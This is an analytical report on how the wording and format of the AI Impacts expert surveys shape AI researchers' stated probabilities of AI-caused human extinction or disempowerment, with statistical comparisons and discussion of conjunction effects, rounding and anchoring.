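# How question wording affects AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk

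## What were AI researchers asked about extinction, and what did they answer?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sends to people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when machines will be able to do various kinds of human work, and how good or bad the consequences will be. AI Impacts and its collaborators ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Since 2022 they have also asked directly for the probability that AI causes human extinction. The answers to that question are far more widely known than the rest of the survey, usually through the claim that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction.

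Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, did much to spread that sentence in 2023. In his version, which BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* quotes from a talk, humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark didn't mention control when he wrote in Time that half of AI researchers give AI "at least a 10% chance of causing ...". *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a rebuttal of the claim, presents both versions together.

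Both men were drawing on the 2022 ESPAI, which contains two results that could be the source of what they said. One comes from the loss-of-control question, which asked how likely it was that humans would fail to control advanced AI, causing extinction or something comparable. The median of the 162 answers was 10%, meaning that at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more. Harris's wording closely matches this question.

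The other candidate is a question about the long-run effects of advanced AI in general (the overall-impact question), which 559 people answered. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome labelled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", which a newspaper could round to half.

Tegmark's sentence could rest on either result. But the 2022 question closest to his words is a third one, on whether AI advances will cause extinction by any route (the general extinction question). Its median answer was 5%, so fewer than half of its 149 respondents gave 10% or more. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so the share may have been only slightly below half.

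### Who gets the survey, and which questions they see

In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, or 17%, some of them partial. The 2023 survey added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), by AI Impacts, reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%. AI Impacts offered each participant $50, after a pilot in which it offered payment to one random group of 1,003 authors but not to another. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Critics have objected to how few people answer and to what kind of people they are. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* gives a response rate of 4 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey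 Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey after reading its questions.

No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. At most stages, the survey software randomly assigns each person one question, or one version of a question. This keeps the survey short and also allows it to test the effects of wording. Groups that receive different versions of a question should differ only by chance, so any gap in their answers too large for chance must come from the versions. If the versions ask about the same thing, the gap is a framing effect, which is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give detecting framing effects as a reason for the design in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal article on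 the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

In 2022, only some respondents received an extinction question, and each of them got one of two versions. The 2023 survey was designed to ask every respondent the overall-impact question and then, at the end, one of three extinction questions. About half got the general version and a quarter got each of the others. The loss-of-control question therefore has only 661 answers from a survey of 2,778 people because only about a quarter of them were shown it. According to AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, 97% of all respondents answered the overall-impact question and 95% answered some version of the extinction question.

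### The four wordings

The overall-impact question, the oldest of the four, dates from 2016. It asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asks "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be" for humanity in the long run. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes. In 2023 they gave, on average, 23% to "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", 29% to "on balance good", 21% to "more or less neutral", 18% to "on balance bad" and 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

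The last outcome gives extinction only as an example, so someone who expects AI to bring a terrible but survivable century might reasonably put that under "extremely bad". Grace wrote that the levels of badness in the question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", and she added two questions in 2022 to clarify them. The general extinction question asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The loss-of-control question asks about the same result but narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts introduced the hundred-year question, which adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

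None of these three questions asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, and none asks about extinction alone. AI Impacts deliberately included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to cover futures in which some people survive but humanity has effectively ended, and it concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much probability respondents gave to literal extinction. Harris and Tegmark both left out the disempowerment part of the phrase, which makes the researchers sound more certain about human deaths than their answers justify.

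### The answers

The figures below come from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' results pages for the two years.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall-impact ("extremely bad") | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Overall-impact ("extremely bad") | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General extinction | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | under half |
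| General extinction | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | at least half |
| Loss-of-control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The table leaves the 2022 means for the two extinction questions blank because Grace and colleagues show them only as bars in a chart. "Under half" and "at least half" follow from the medians.

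The mean is the ordinary average, and in every row where it appears it is well above the median. A few high answers can pull it up this way. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 84%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 20%, although only one of the five answered above 10%. The real answers also varied widely. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, while nearly half put it at 10% or more. For the general question in 2023, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%, so a writer who reports the mean gives a figure about three times as high as one who reports the median, for the same 1,321 respondents.

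Grace and colleagues describe the last column in their abstract as the share of respondents giving "at least" a 10% chance, but in the body of the article as the share giving a "greater than 10%" chance. Only the first description can be right for the loss-of-control question. If 51% of respondents had answered above 10%, the median would also be above 10%, but it is exactly 10%. Because survey respondents favor round numbers, the shares matching the two descriptions could easily differ by many percentage points.

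The famous claim that half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more holds for only one of the four wordings in the larger 2023 survey. On the loss-of-control question, which 661 people answered this time instead of 162, 51% gave at least 10%. The share is below half on the other three wordings, and not especially close to half on the overall-impact question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same article, summarise all four as a range from 37.8% to 51.4%. "Half of AI researchers" is therefore the top of the range, and is accurate as long as the claim includes the question's words about control and disempowerment. AI Impacts prefers the more cautious summary that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more, which is true for every row of the table.

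The 48% from 2022 and the 51% from 2023 come from different questions, so they don't show that concern rose slightly. On the overall-impact question, the only one with a published share for both years, the proportion of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% fell by ten percentage points, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. The 2023 survey drew on authors from six venues, up from two in 2022, although Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones.

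Later papers cite different figures from these rows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the hundred-year mean, 14.4%, as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk", omitting that the question also covered disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) prints the general question in full with both its median and its mean, which is the safest practice of the three. A reader who saw these figures separately might not realize that they all come from one survey in October 2023.

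The 2024 survey would add another year to the table, but its results appear to be still unpublished as of December 2026. AI Impacts described them in October 2025 as "coming soon". In March 2026 the creator of Manifold's prediction market on the next median, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), decided to extend its deadline to wait for them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That result measures a policy preference and can't be used as an estimate of the probability of extinction.

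### How much wording matters elsewhere in the survey

ESPAI's largest differences between wordings are in the forecast dates. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI would be feasible and others when "full automation of labor" would be, meaning that machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

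The gap is very strange at first sight, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet it has exceeded sixty years in each of the three surveys with published results. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they note that the questions differ in more than the word "occupation". Only respondents given the HLMI question are told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only those given the occupation questions first consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before giving a date for all occupations. Respondents may also have interpreted the two questions differently, which would explain part of the gap. Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest that some may have had physical work in mind for occupations but not for tasks, or may have estimated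 when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility.

A second experiment is cleaner because the definition of HLMI stays fixed. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents to the HLMI question three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. It gave the other half three dates and asked for the probability of HLMI by each one. The analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's three pairs of year and probability, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average reached 50%. If people had settled forecasts, the two methods would give about the same result. In 2023, the result was 17 years for respondents given probabilities and 34 years for those given dates. The 2022 survey found the same effect, with 29 years against 46, and the 2016 survey found it as well.

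The differences between the extinction estimates look modest next to these numbers. Fixing years instead of probabilities doubles the estimated wait for HLMI, and asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadruples it, from 24 years to 93. Across the three extinction questions, the highest mean in 2023 is about a third above the lowest. The medians range from 5% to 10%, but the answers cluster on round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next. The number of years until HLMI is also the same quantity however AI Impacts asks for it, whereas the hundred-year and loss-of-control questions describe narrower events than the general extinction question, so respondents could reasonably give them different probabilities.

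## Are the gaps caused by wording?

The extinction questions describe different events, so different answers aren't necessarily a framing effect. A researcher could reasonably give 16% to one and 14% to another. But some of these events include others, and the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one.

### The order coherent answers should take

Probabilities are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, one of which is that an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Every future in which humans fail to control advanced AI and die out as a result is also a future in which AI advances cause extinction. AI advances could also cause extinction without a loss of control, for example if a government used obedient AI to build a weapon that killed everyone. So a coherent researcher's answer to the loss-of-control question can't be higher than their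 answer to the general one. The same is true of their answer to the hundred-year question, since the general question has no time limit.

Each question went to different researchers, so, as AI Impacts notes, there is "no logical requirement that their answers cohere". That is true of any two individuals, but if every researcher's views were coherent, the estimates from large random groups would also be in the right order, apart from sampling error.

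The hundred-year question fits the rule, with a mean of 14.4% in 2023 against 16.2% for the general question. Taken at face value, respondents put about nine-tenths of the risk in the next hundred years. This is consistent with the view of a commenter in the LessWrong thread *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, who thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lay further off.

The loss-of-control question covers a narrower set of outcomes than the general question, yet it drew higher estimates, with a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10%. The same happened in 2022. Grace called the 2022 medians weird and suggested that they might differ because different people had answered. AI Impacts gave noise and the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture, as possible causes.

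### Could the violation be chance?

Grace and colleagues' preprint gives the number of answers, the mean and the standard deviation for each extinction question in both years, including the 2022 means that the journal article shows only as bars. These figures are enough to test whether noise explains the gaps. The calculation below is original to this report.

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their mean. From two groups' standard deviations (s) and sizes (n) comes the standard error of the difference between their means, which is roughly how far that difference would stray by luck alone:

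standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

In 2023, the standard deviation was 26 points for the 661 loss-of-control answers and 23 points for the 1,321 general answers. The standard error of the difference between the two means is √(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) = √(1.02 + 0.40), or about 1.2 points. For 2022, it is √(26.2²/162 + 22.1²/149), or about 2.7 points.

| Comparison of means | Difference (points) | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
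|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control minus general, 2023 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Loss-of-control minus general, 2022 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| General minus hundred-year, 2023 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Statisticians usually start to doubt that a gap is due to chance when it reaches about two standard errors. If the two questions had the same average, a gap as large as the one in 2023 would turn up in about 7 surveys out of 1,000, and one as large as 2022's in about 80. Pooling the two years, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a difference of 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1, so chance is a poor explanation. The hundred-year gap is in the expected direction but is not clearly different from zero, so the time limit may not have affected the answers.

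The violation is weaker on other measures. In 2023, 51% of the loss-of-control group gave at least 10%, against 47% of the general group, and a four-point difference between groups of this size is only about 1.7 standard errors. It still doubled the median, because so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%. The means are further apart because of the high answers. The middle half of answers spans 29 points in the loss-of-control group and 19 in the general group. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, illustrates how little low answers affect a mean: 1% and 10% average 5.5%, and 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%. The evidence suggests that more people give high numbers when the question mentions control, but it does little to establish whether the typical respondent's estimate changes.

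Some wording changes in the same survey had no visible effect. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and for half the respondents they added work on biased AI models to the list of examples. The two groups' answers differed by about 0.6 standard errors.

### Why naming a cause can raise an estimate

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described errors like this one in 1983. In one of their experiments, some people estimated the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The earthquake version got higher estimates, although it describes only one way such a flood could happen. In this error, called the conjunction effect, people judge an outcome with a specific cause to be more likely than the outcome alone, which is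 impossible. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to representativeness and also found it among professional forecasters.

The two ESPAI questions differ in much the same way. "Future AI advances" names no route to extinction, so respondents have to think of one themselves, while "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" names the route that people worried about AI discuss most.

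No ESPAI respondent saw both versions of the question, so a common defence of this error doesn't apply to them. The defence is that people who rate a flood with an earthquake as more likely than a flood have seen both descriptions together, and take "a flood" to mean one without an earthquake.

The same result could also arise without any error in reasoning. The loss-of-control question asks about human inability to control AI "causing human extinction", and a hurried reader could take the inability for granted. That reader would then estimate how likely extinction is *if* humans can't control advanced AI, which could be higher than the chance of extinction overall without any inconsistency. This misreading would still be an effect of wording, but it wouldn't be evidence about how well AI researchers reason. One way to separate the two explanations would be to give another group the general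 question with "for example through loss of control" added. Their answers should rise if the conjunction effect is at work, but the misreading gives no reason to expect a rise.

### The larger gap

In 2023 the overall-impact question produced the lowest mean of the four, 9% against 14% to 19% on the direct questions, although its wording should produce the highest. Its worst outcome, "extremely bad", includes disasters other than extinction. Respondents are also told to assume that HLMI will exist, which should raise the estimates of those who doubt that it will and think it would add to the danger.

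The 7-point gap between this question and the general one is too large to be due to chance. Answers between 0% and 100% that average 9% can't have a standard deviation above 29 points, and even with a standard deviation that large, the gap would be more than eight standard errors.

Two ideas from the psychology of judgment could explain it. Tversky and Derek Koehler set out the first, support theory, in 1994. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A against its alternative B is then

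P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Spelling out what B contains tends to increase its support, because people think of possibilities they would have overlooked, and so the probability of A falls. In the general extinction question the alternative is simply that AI doesn't cause extinction. In the overall-impact question it becomes four listed outcomes, from "extremely good" to "on balance bad". If extinction has a support of 1 and the unlisted alternative a support of about 5, the answer is about 16%. If listing the four outcomes doubles their support to 10, the answer drops to 9%. Those happen to be the 2023 means, so support theory can account for the gap if the list has an effect of that size.

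The second idea is partition dependence, which Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described in 2005. They found that people who divide probability among categories start near an equal split and don't move far enough away from it. With five categories, this would pull each estimate towards 20%. AI Impacts reports 2023 means of 23%, 29%, 21% and 18% for the other four outcomes. These are all fairly close to 20%, but real opinions could produce the same figures.

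A pull towards 20% would raise the figure for "extremely bad", so it can't by itself explain why that figure is so low. But a person asked for a single probability may think of two outcomes, happening and not happening, and start near 50%. Suppose each answer is a weighted average of the respondent's real opinion and the equal split. The two means, 9% and 16.2%, then fit a weight of 24% on the equal split and a real opinion of about 5.5%. This is only an illustration, since two unknowns can always be fitted to two numbers. The same weight also can't apply to everyone, because then nobody would answer the general question below 12%, and the median answer was 5%. If the pull exists, it must be strong in some people and weak or absent in the rest.

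### A trend that depends on the question

Neither theory easily explains the 2022 results. The mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, and the mean for the general extinction question was 15.7%. That 1.7-point gap could be due to chance. AI Impacts asked the same two questions in 2023, and the gap grew to 7 points. If listing the alternatives lowers the estimate, it should have done so in both years.

| Question | Mean in 2022 | Mean in 2023 |
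|---|---|---|
| Overall-impact ("extremely bad") | 14% | 9% |
| General extinction | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Loss-of-control | 20.5% | 19.4% |

A journalist could therefore use the same two surveys to report that AI researchers had become much less worried or that they hadn't changed their minds. The fall on the overall-impact question is at least three standard errors, while the changes on the other two questions are well within what chance could produce. By the same method as before, the trends on the overall-impact and general questions differ by at least 2.2 standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The overall-impact mean had also been 9% in 2016, so the 2022 figure may be the unusual one.

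A change in who took part is an unlikely cause, because less worried participants would probably lower the answers to every question. Question order is a more likely cause. AI Impacts changed the "order and flow" of the survey for 2023. According to its methods FAQ, the first mention of human extinction came on the third page, and the direct extinction question came at the end. In between, some respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI would pursue badly specified goals to harmful extremes. Reading that could raise a later estimate of extinction. But people who remembered giving 5% to "extremely bad" might repeat it at the end, which would narrow the gap.

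Respondents may also have meant different things by "extremely bad". Someone who expects AI systems to take over running the world would count that as disempowerment on the direct questions, but might call it "on balance bad" here. The LessWrong commenter went further, suggesting that the answers are consistent if some people think severe disempowerment is good. The average respondent gave 18% to "on balance bad" in 2023, which could include the missing 7 points. This explanation would make the answers consistent, but it has the same weakness as support theory, because there is no obvious reason why people would have read the words so differently a year earlier.

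Nearly every 2023 respondent answered both the overall-impact question and one of the direct ones, and AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone can compare each person's two numbers. If the gap comes from different readings, people who gave extinction a higher probability than "extremely bad" should also have given "on balance bad" a high probability. If it comes from order, people who happened to be assigned Russell's argument should have given higher answers at the end of the survey than people who weren't. Adamczewski reanalyzed the same data, but he studied the timing of human-level AI, so his work doesn't settle the question.

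### The case that the answers are robust

Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, put much less weight on these gaps. In the journal article, they call the answers to the extinction questions "mostly consistent" and close to those on the overall-impact question. They regard the similarity across questions, surveys and groups of respondents as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or something like it. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance, however the survey words the question.

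That claim is well supported. All four medians in 2023 were 5% or 10%. The median on the direct questions was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the result doesn't depend on people with a special interest in the subject. According to the FAQ, the median would still be 5% in a worst case where the least worried 5% of people quit early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question.

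Wording can still matter a lot when the median is 5%. The same median is compatible with a mean of 9% or 16%, and with a mean that falls by a third in a year or doesn't fall at all. The average estimate and the share of researchers with estimates above 10% therefore depend on how the question is worded.

Some of the authors' inferences from the similarity are also doubtful. They suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or comparable disempowerment, because the two kinds of question got similar answers. Yet the mean for extinction and disempowerment was nearly twice the mean for the category that supposedly contains them, so the figures can't show what that category consists of. Another argument, in the FAQ, is that people who give at least 5% to a narrower version of the risk would give at least as much to the general one. That would follow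 if respondents' answers were consistent, but as a group, their answers to the loss-of-control question weren't. The 5% median doesn't depend on this argument, since it comes entirely from the 1,321 people who got the general question.

Thomas Dietterich's objection is harder to test with the survey's data. He told Scientific American that many of the questions come from an "existential-risk perspective" and argued that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it. If he is right, the effect could raise the answers to all four questions. Comparing those answers wouldn't reveal it, because all four questions mention human extinction.

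## What does a respondent mean by 5% or 10%?

Few people have a belief about human extinction nearly as exact as an answer of 5%, although the comparisons so far treat such answers as exact measurements. Someone who thinks the risk is real but small has to turn that thought into a number, and their choice depends partly on how they round and partly on which numbers they have just seen.

### Rounding

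Survey researchers call the clustering of answers on round numbers heaping. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied it in 2010, using a large American survey that asks older people for the percent chance of various events in their lives. Nearly all the answers were multiples of five, apart from some very close to 0% or 100%, and some people rounded much more coarsely than others. Manski and Molinari inferred each person's rounding habit from their answers to many questions, then replaced every answer with a range. An answer of 10% from someone who only uses multiples of ten could mean anything from 5% to 15%, while an answer of 5% from someone who uses multiples of five could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. So two AI researchers who both think the risk is about 6% might answer 5% and 10%.

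In some fields, rounding a probability estimate removes useful information as well as noise. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that rounding 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events into the coarse categories of ordinary language made them less accurate. But those forecasters could learn from how earlier questions turned out, which nobody can do with extinction.

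Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ESPAI respondents answered exactly 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, although anyone could make one from the anonymized data. One published breakdown does offer evidence of a cluster at 10%. Grace and colleagues divided the overall-impact answers by how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They report that 68% of those who had thought little about it gave a "greater than 10%" chance to an *extremely good* outcome. But they also report a median of 10% for that group, which means at most half of it answered above 10%. The 68% is almost certainly the share who answered 10% or more. If so, at least 18% of the group answered exactly 10%.

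The text on the extinction results makes the same error, although the preprint's chart of those shares is correctly labeled "10% or higher". Because many respondents answer exactly 10%, the choice of phrase can affect the share more than the choice of question. In the example above, the stricter phrase lowers the share by at least 18 percentage points, while the shares for the three extinction questions differ by only about ten.

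### How four people can double a median

Suppose that 53 of 100 people answer 5% or less, including at least four who answer exactly 5%, and the other 47 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If four people change their answer from 5% to 10%, the two middle answers become 10%, so the median doubles, while the mean rises by only 4 × 5 / 100 = 0.2 percentage points.

Those are roughly the 2023 results for the general question, where 47% gave at least 10%, and the loss-of-control question, where 51% did. A shift of four people in a hundred can double the median from 5% to 10%, but it explains very little of the 3.2-point gap between the means. The loss-of-control median could also have fallen below 10% by chance. With 661 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 46th percentile to the 54th, and about 49% of the answers were below 10%.

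When many respondents give the same answer, the median can also stay the same despite a large shift in opinion. The overall-impact median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, although the share giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points. That change is much larger than the one that separates 5% from 10% in the paragraph above. The 5% median that AI Impacts has repeatedly found is therefore weaker evidence of steady opinion than it seems.

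Answers of 50% create a different problem for means. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that some people who answer 50% are using "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. These answers produce a spike at 50% that researchers call the fifty-fifty blip. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that participants were less prone to the blip when they stated probabilities in numbers rather than words, so the ESPAI format may help a little. But it wouldn't take many such answers to distort the mean. If 8 of every 100 people who answered the general question typed 50% to mean "don't know", they supplied 4 points of its 16.2% mean, and without them the mean would be about 13%.

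Elsewhere in the survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much computing power, funding or other inputs. They got many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that people had misunderstood the question. They also had to edit some typed answers. For example, they recorded "<20" as 20, even though the respondent had given an upper limit.

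### Numbers that respondents had already seen

Anchoring is a respondent's tendency to shift an answer towards a number they have just seen or thought of. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

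Heaping and anchoring can both produce a cluster of answers at 10%. In heaping, people round a belief they already hold, so their answers land fairly close to it, sometimes above and sometimes below. An anchor instead shifts the answers of everyone who sees it in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. It has the most influence on people who had no settled belief.

The wording of ESPAI may have anchored some respondents to 10%. Before they reached the extinction question, half of the 2023 respondents had estimated how many years it would take until machines had "a small chance (10%)", "an even chance (50%)" and "a high chance (90%)" of managing various tasks. Any of them who thought there was a small chance of extinction had just read that a small chance is 10%. Another part of the survey used a verbal scale on which "unlikely" covered 10% to 40%.

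No one appears to have tested whether any of this affected the extinction answers, though the survey data would allow it. The software randomly assigned respondents to see either fixed probabilities or fixed dates, so comparing the two halves' extinction answers would take only an afternoon. With about 2,600 answers across the three extinction questions, the standard error of the difference in means would be roughly 0.9 points, so an effect of two points or more should be detectable. The respondents who saw fixed dates each typed a dozen probabilities for four tasks, which is also the kind of record that Manski and Molinari's method requires.

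### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest known effect of question format on extinction estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated the chances of various catastrophes. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 members of the public. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, describes these respondents as college graduates, "largely from the UK and US".

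The institute first asked these people for percentages. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. It then asked the same sample to fill in X in "1-in-X" after reading ten examples of events with known probabilities, including tossing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

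The AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. In the second answer, the typical participant rated AI a hundred times less likely to wipe out humanity this century than lightning was to kill any one person.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thinks people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that comparisons might help. He recalled an interviewer asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the risk of AI causing extinction. She called herself an optimist and, when pressed for a number, said maybe 15%.

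The cause of the drop is hard to identify because the institute both showed participants examples and changed the answer format. In a percentage box, most of the numbers that come to mind lie between 1 and 100, and anything much smaller needs a decimal point and several zeros. In a 1-in-X box, participants can make an estimate ten times smaller by adding one zero. Being asked the same question again, right after a list of rare events, may also have suggested to participants that their first answer was too high.

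Older experiments separated the effects of the two changes, though not for extinction. Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, asked people about unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the estimates, and showing people comparison risks did not reduce this effect. The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while changing estimates of likelier ones less. So either change could have lowered the XPT answers.

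That result also offers some support for the lower numbers, since comparisons seem to correct people's estimates more than they lower all of them. But it shows an improvement only for hazards already known to be rare, and people disagree about whether extinction from AI is one of those.

The examples may themselves have been anchors. Karger's team tested this by removing the lowest ones and asking again, and several people gave the lowest probability on the new list. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" means something like "as unlikely as anything you've shown me", and it would be a mistake to use it in a calculation. The original 2% has the same problem, because it may only have meant "a small percentage".

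### Does this apply to AI researchers?

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace considers whether people who say 5% mean a far smaller chance, and thinks this is unlikely to be a big issue. Her simplest argument is that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why they would enter 5%. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions, but notes that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. Even if 30% of respondents entered 1% and meant zero, the mean would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

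Some researchers do seem to type tiny numbers when they mean them. The middle half of the answers to the hundred-year question spans 19.9 percentage points, most likely because the quartiles are 0.1% and 20%. If so, about a quarter of that group answered 0.1% or less. Some public surveys don't allow answers that small. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 study in which the lowest option was 1%, labeled "No chance, almost no chance".

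But Grace's argument assumes that the respondent has a tiny number in mind and then rounds it, which doesn't fit the XPT participants. They gave medians of 2% and 5%, but the same sample later gave medians in the tens of millions to one. It seems more likely that they had a vague sense of "small" and chose a number that looked small on the scale they were given. A respondent could arrive at 5% this way, and Khan's "maybe 15%" may be another example.

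Grace's stronger argument concerns the answers above 5%. If people who answer 5% really mean less than 1%, she asks, what do people who answer 10% or 50% mean? It would be strange if many people believed the risk was above 10% and hardly anyone believed it was around 5%. If the answers above 5% are taken at face value, the mean on the general question would stay above 13% even if everyone who answered 5% or less meant zero, because those lower answers contribute at most about 2.7 points to the average of 16.2%.

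The true median, however, would be tiny if all of the roughly 53% of respondents who answered below 10% meant something tiny. Researchers would then fall into two groups with almost nobody in between. That is possible, but it is a lot to assume, and I know of no evidence for it.

Grace also points out that the XPT effect is extreme, surprising and, to her knowledge, a one-off, and that even if it is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable. Persoskie and Downs found a strong effect of scale in experiments seven years before the tournament, so the general phenomenon is less of a one-off, though a drop by a factor of several hundred thousand does seem to be unique to the XPT survey. The higher answers aren't necessarily more reliable either, because a result that casts doubt on 1 in 30 million also casts doubt on 2%.

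Finally, she argues that if examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about AI would have come across such examples and lowered their estimates, but they give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her evidence is the breakdown by amount of thought, in which 71% of people who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little.

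The 71% can't be right, because the median answer in that group was 5%. The group's 41% for extremely good outcomes is also impossible, because its median there was 15%. Both problems disappear if someone swapped the two numbers. The figures for extremely bad outcomes are then 41% for people who had thought more and 34% for those who had thought little, and the two groups together average 38%, which matches the result for the whole survey. So people who have thought more seem more worried, but by much less than the published table suggests. On the direct extinction questions, their median was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little.

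As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may also think about a subject *because* it worries them. And someone can read about AI for years without ever writing a probability as 1 in X. The breakdown is decent evidence that reflection doesn't make AI researchers' estimates fall sharply, but it can't show how a change of format would affect them.

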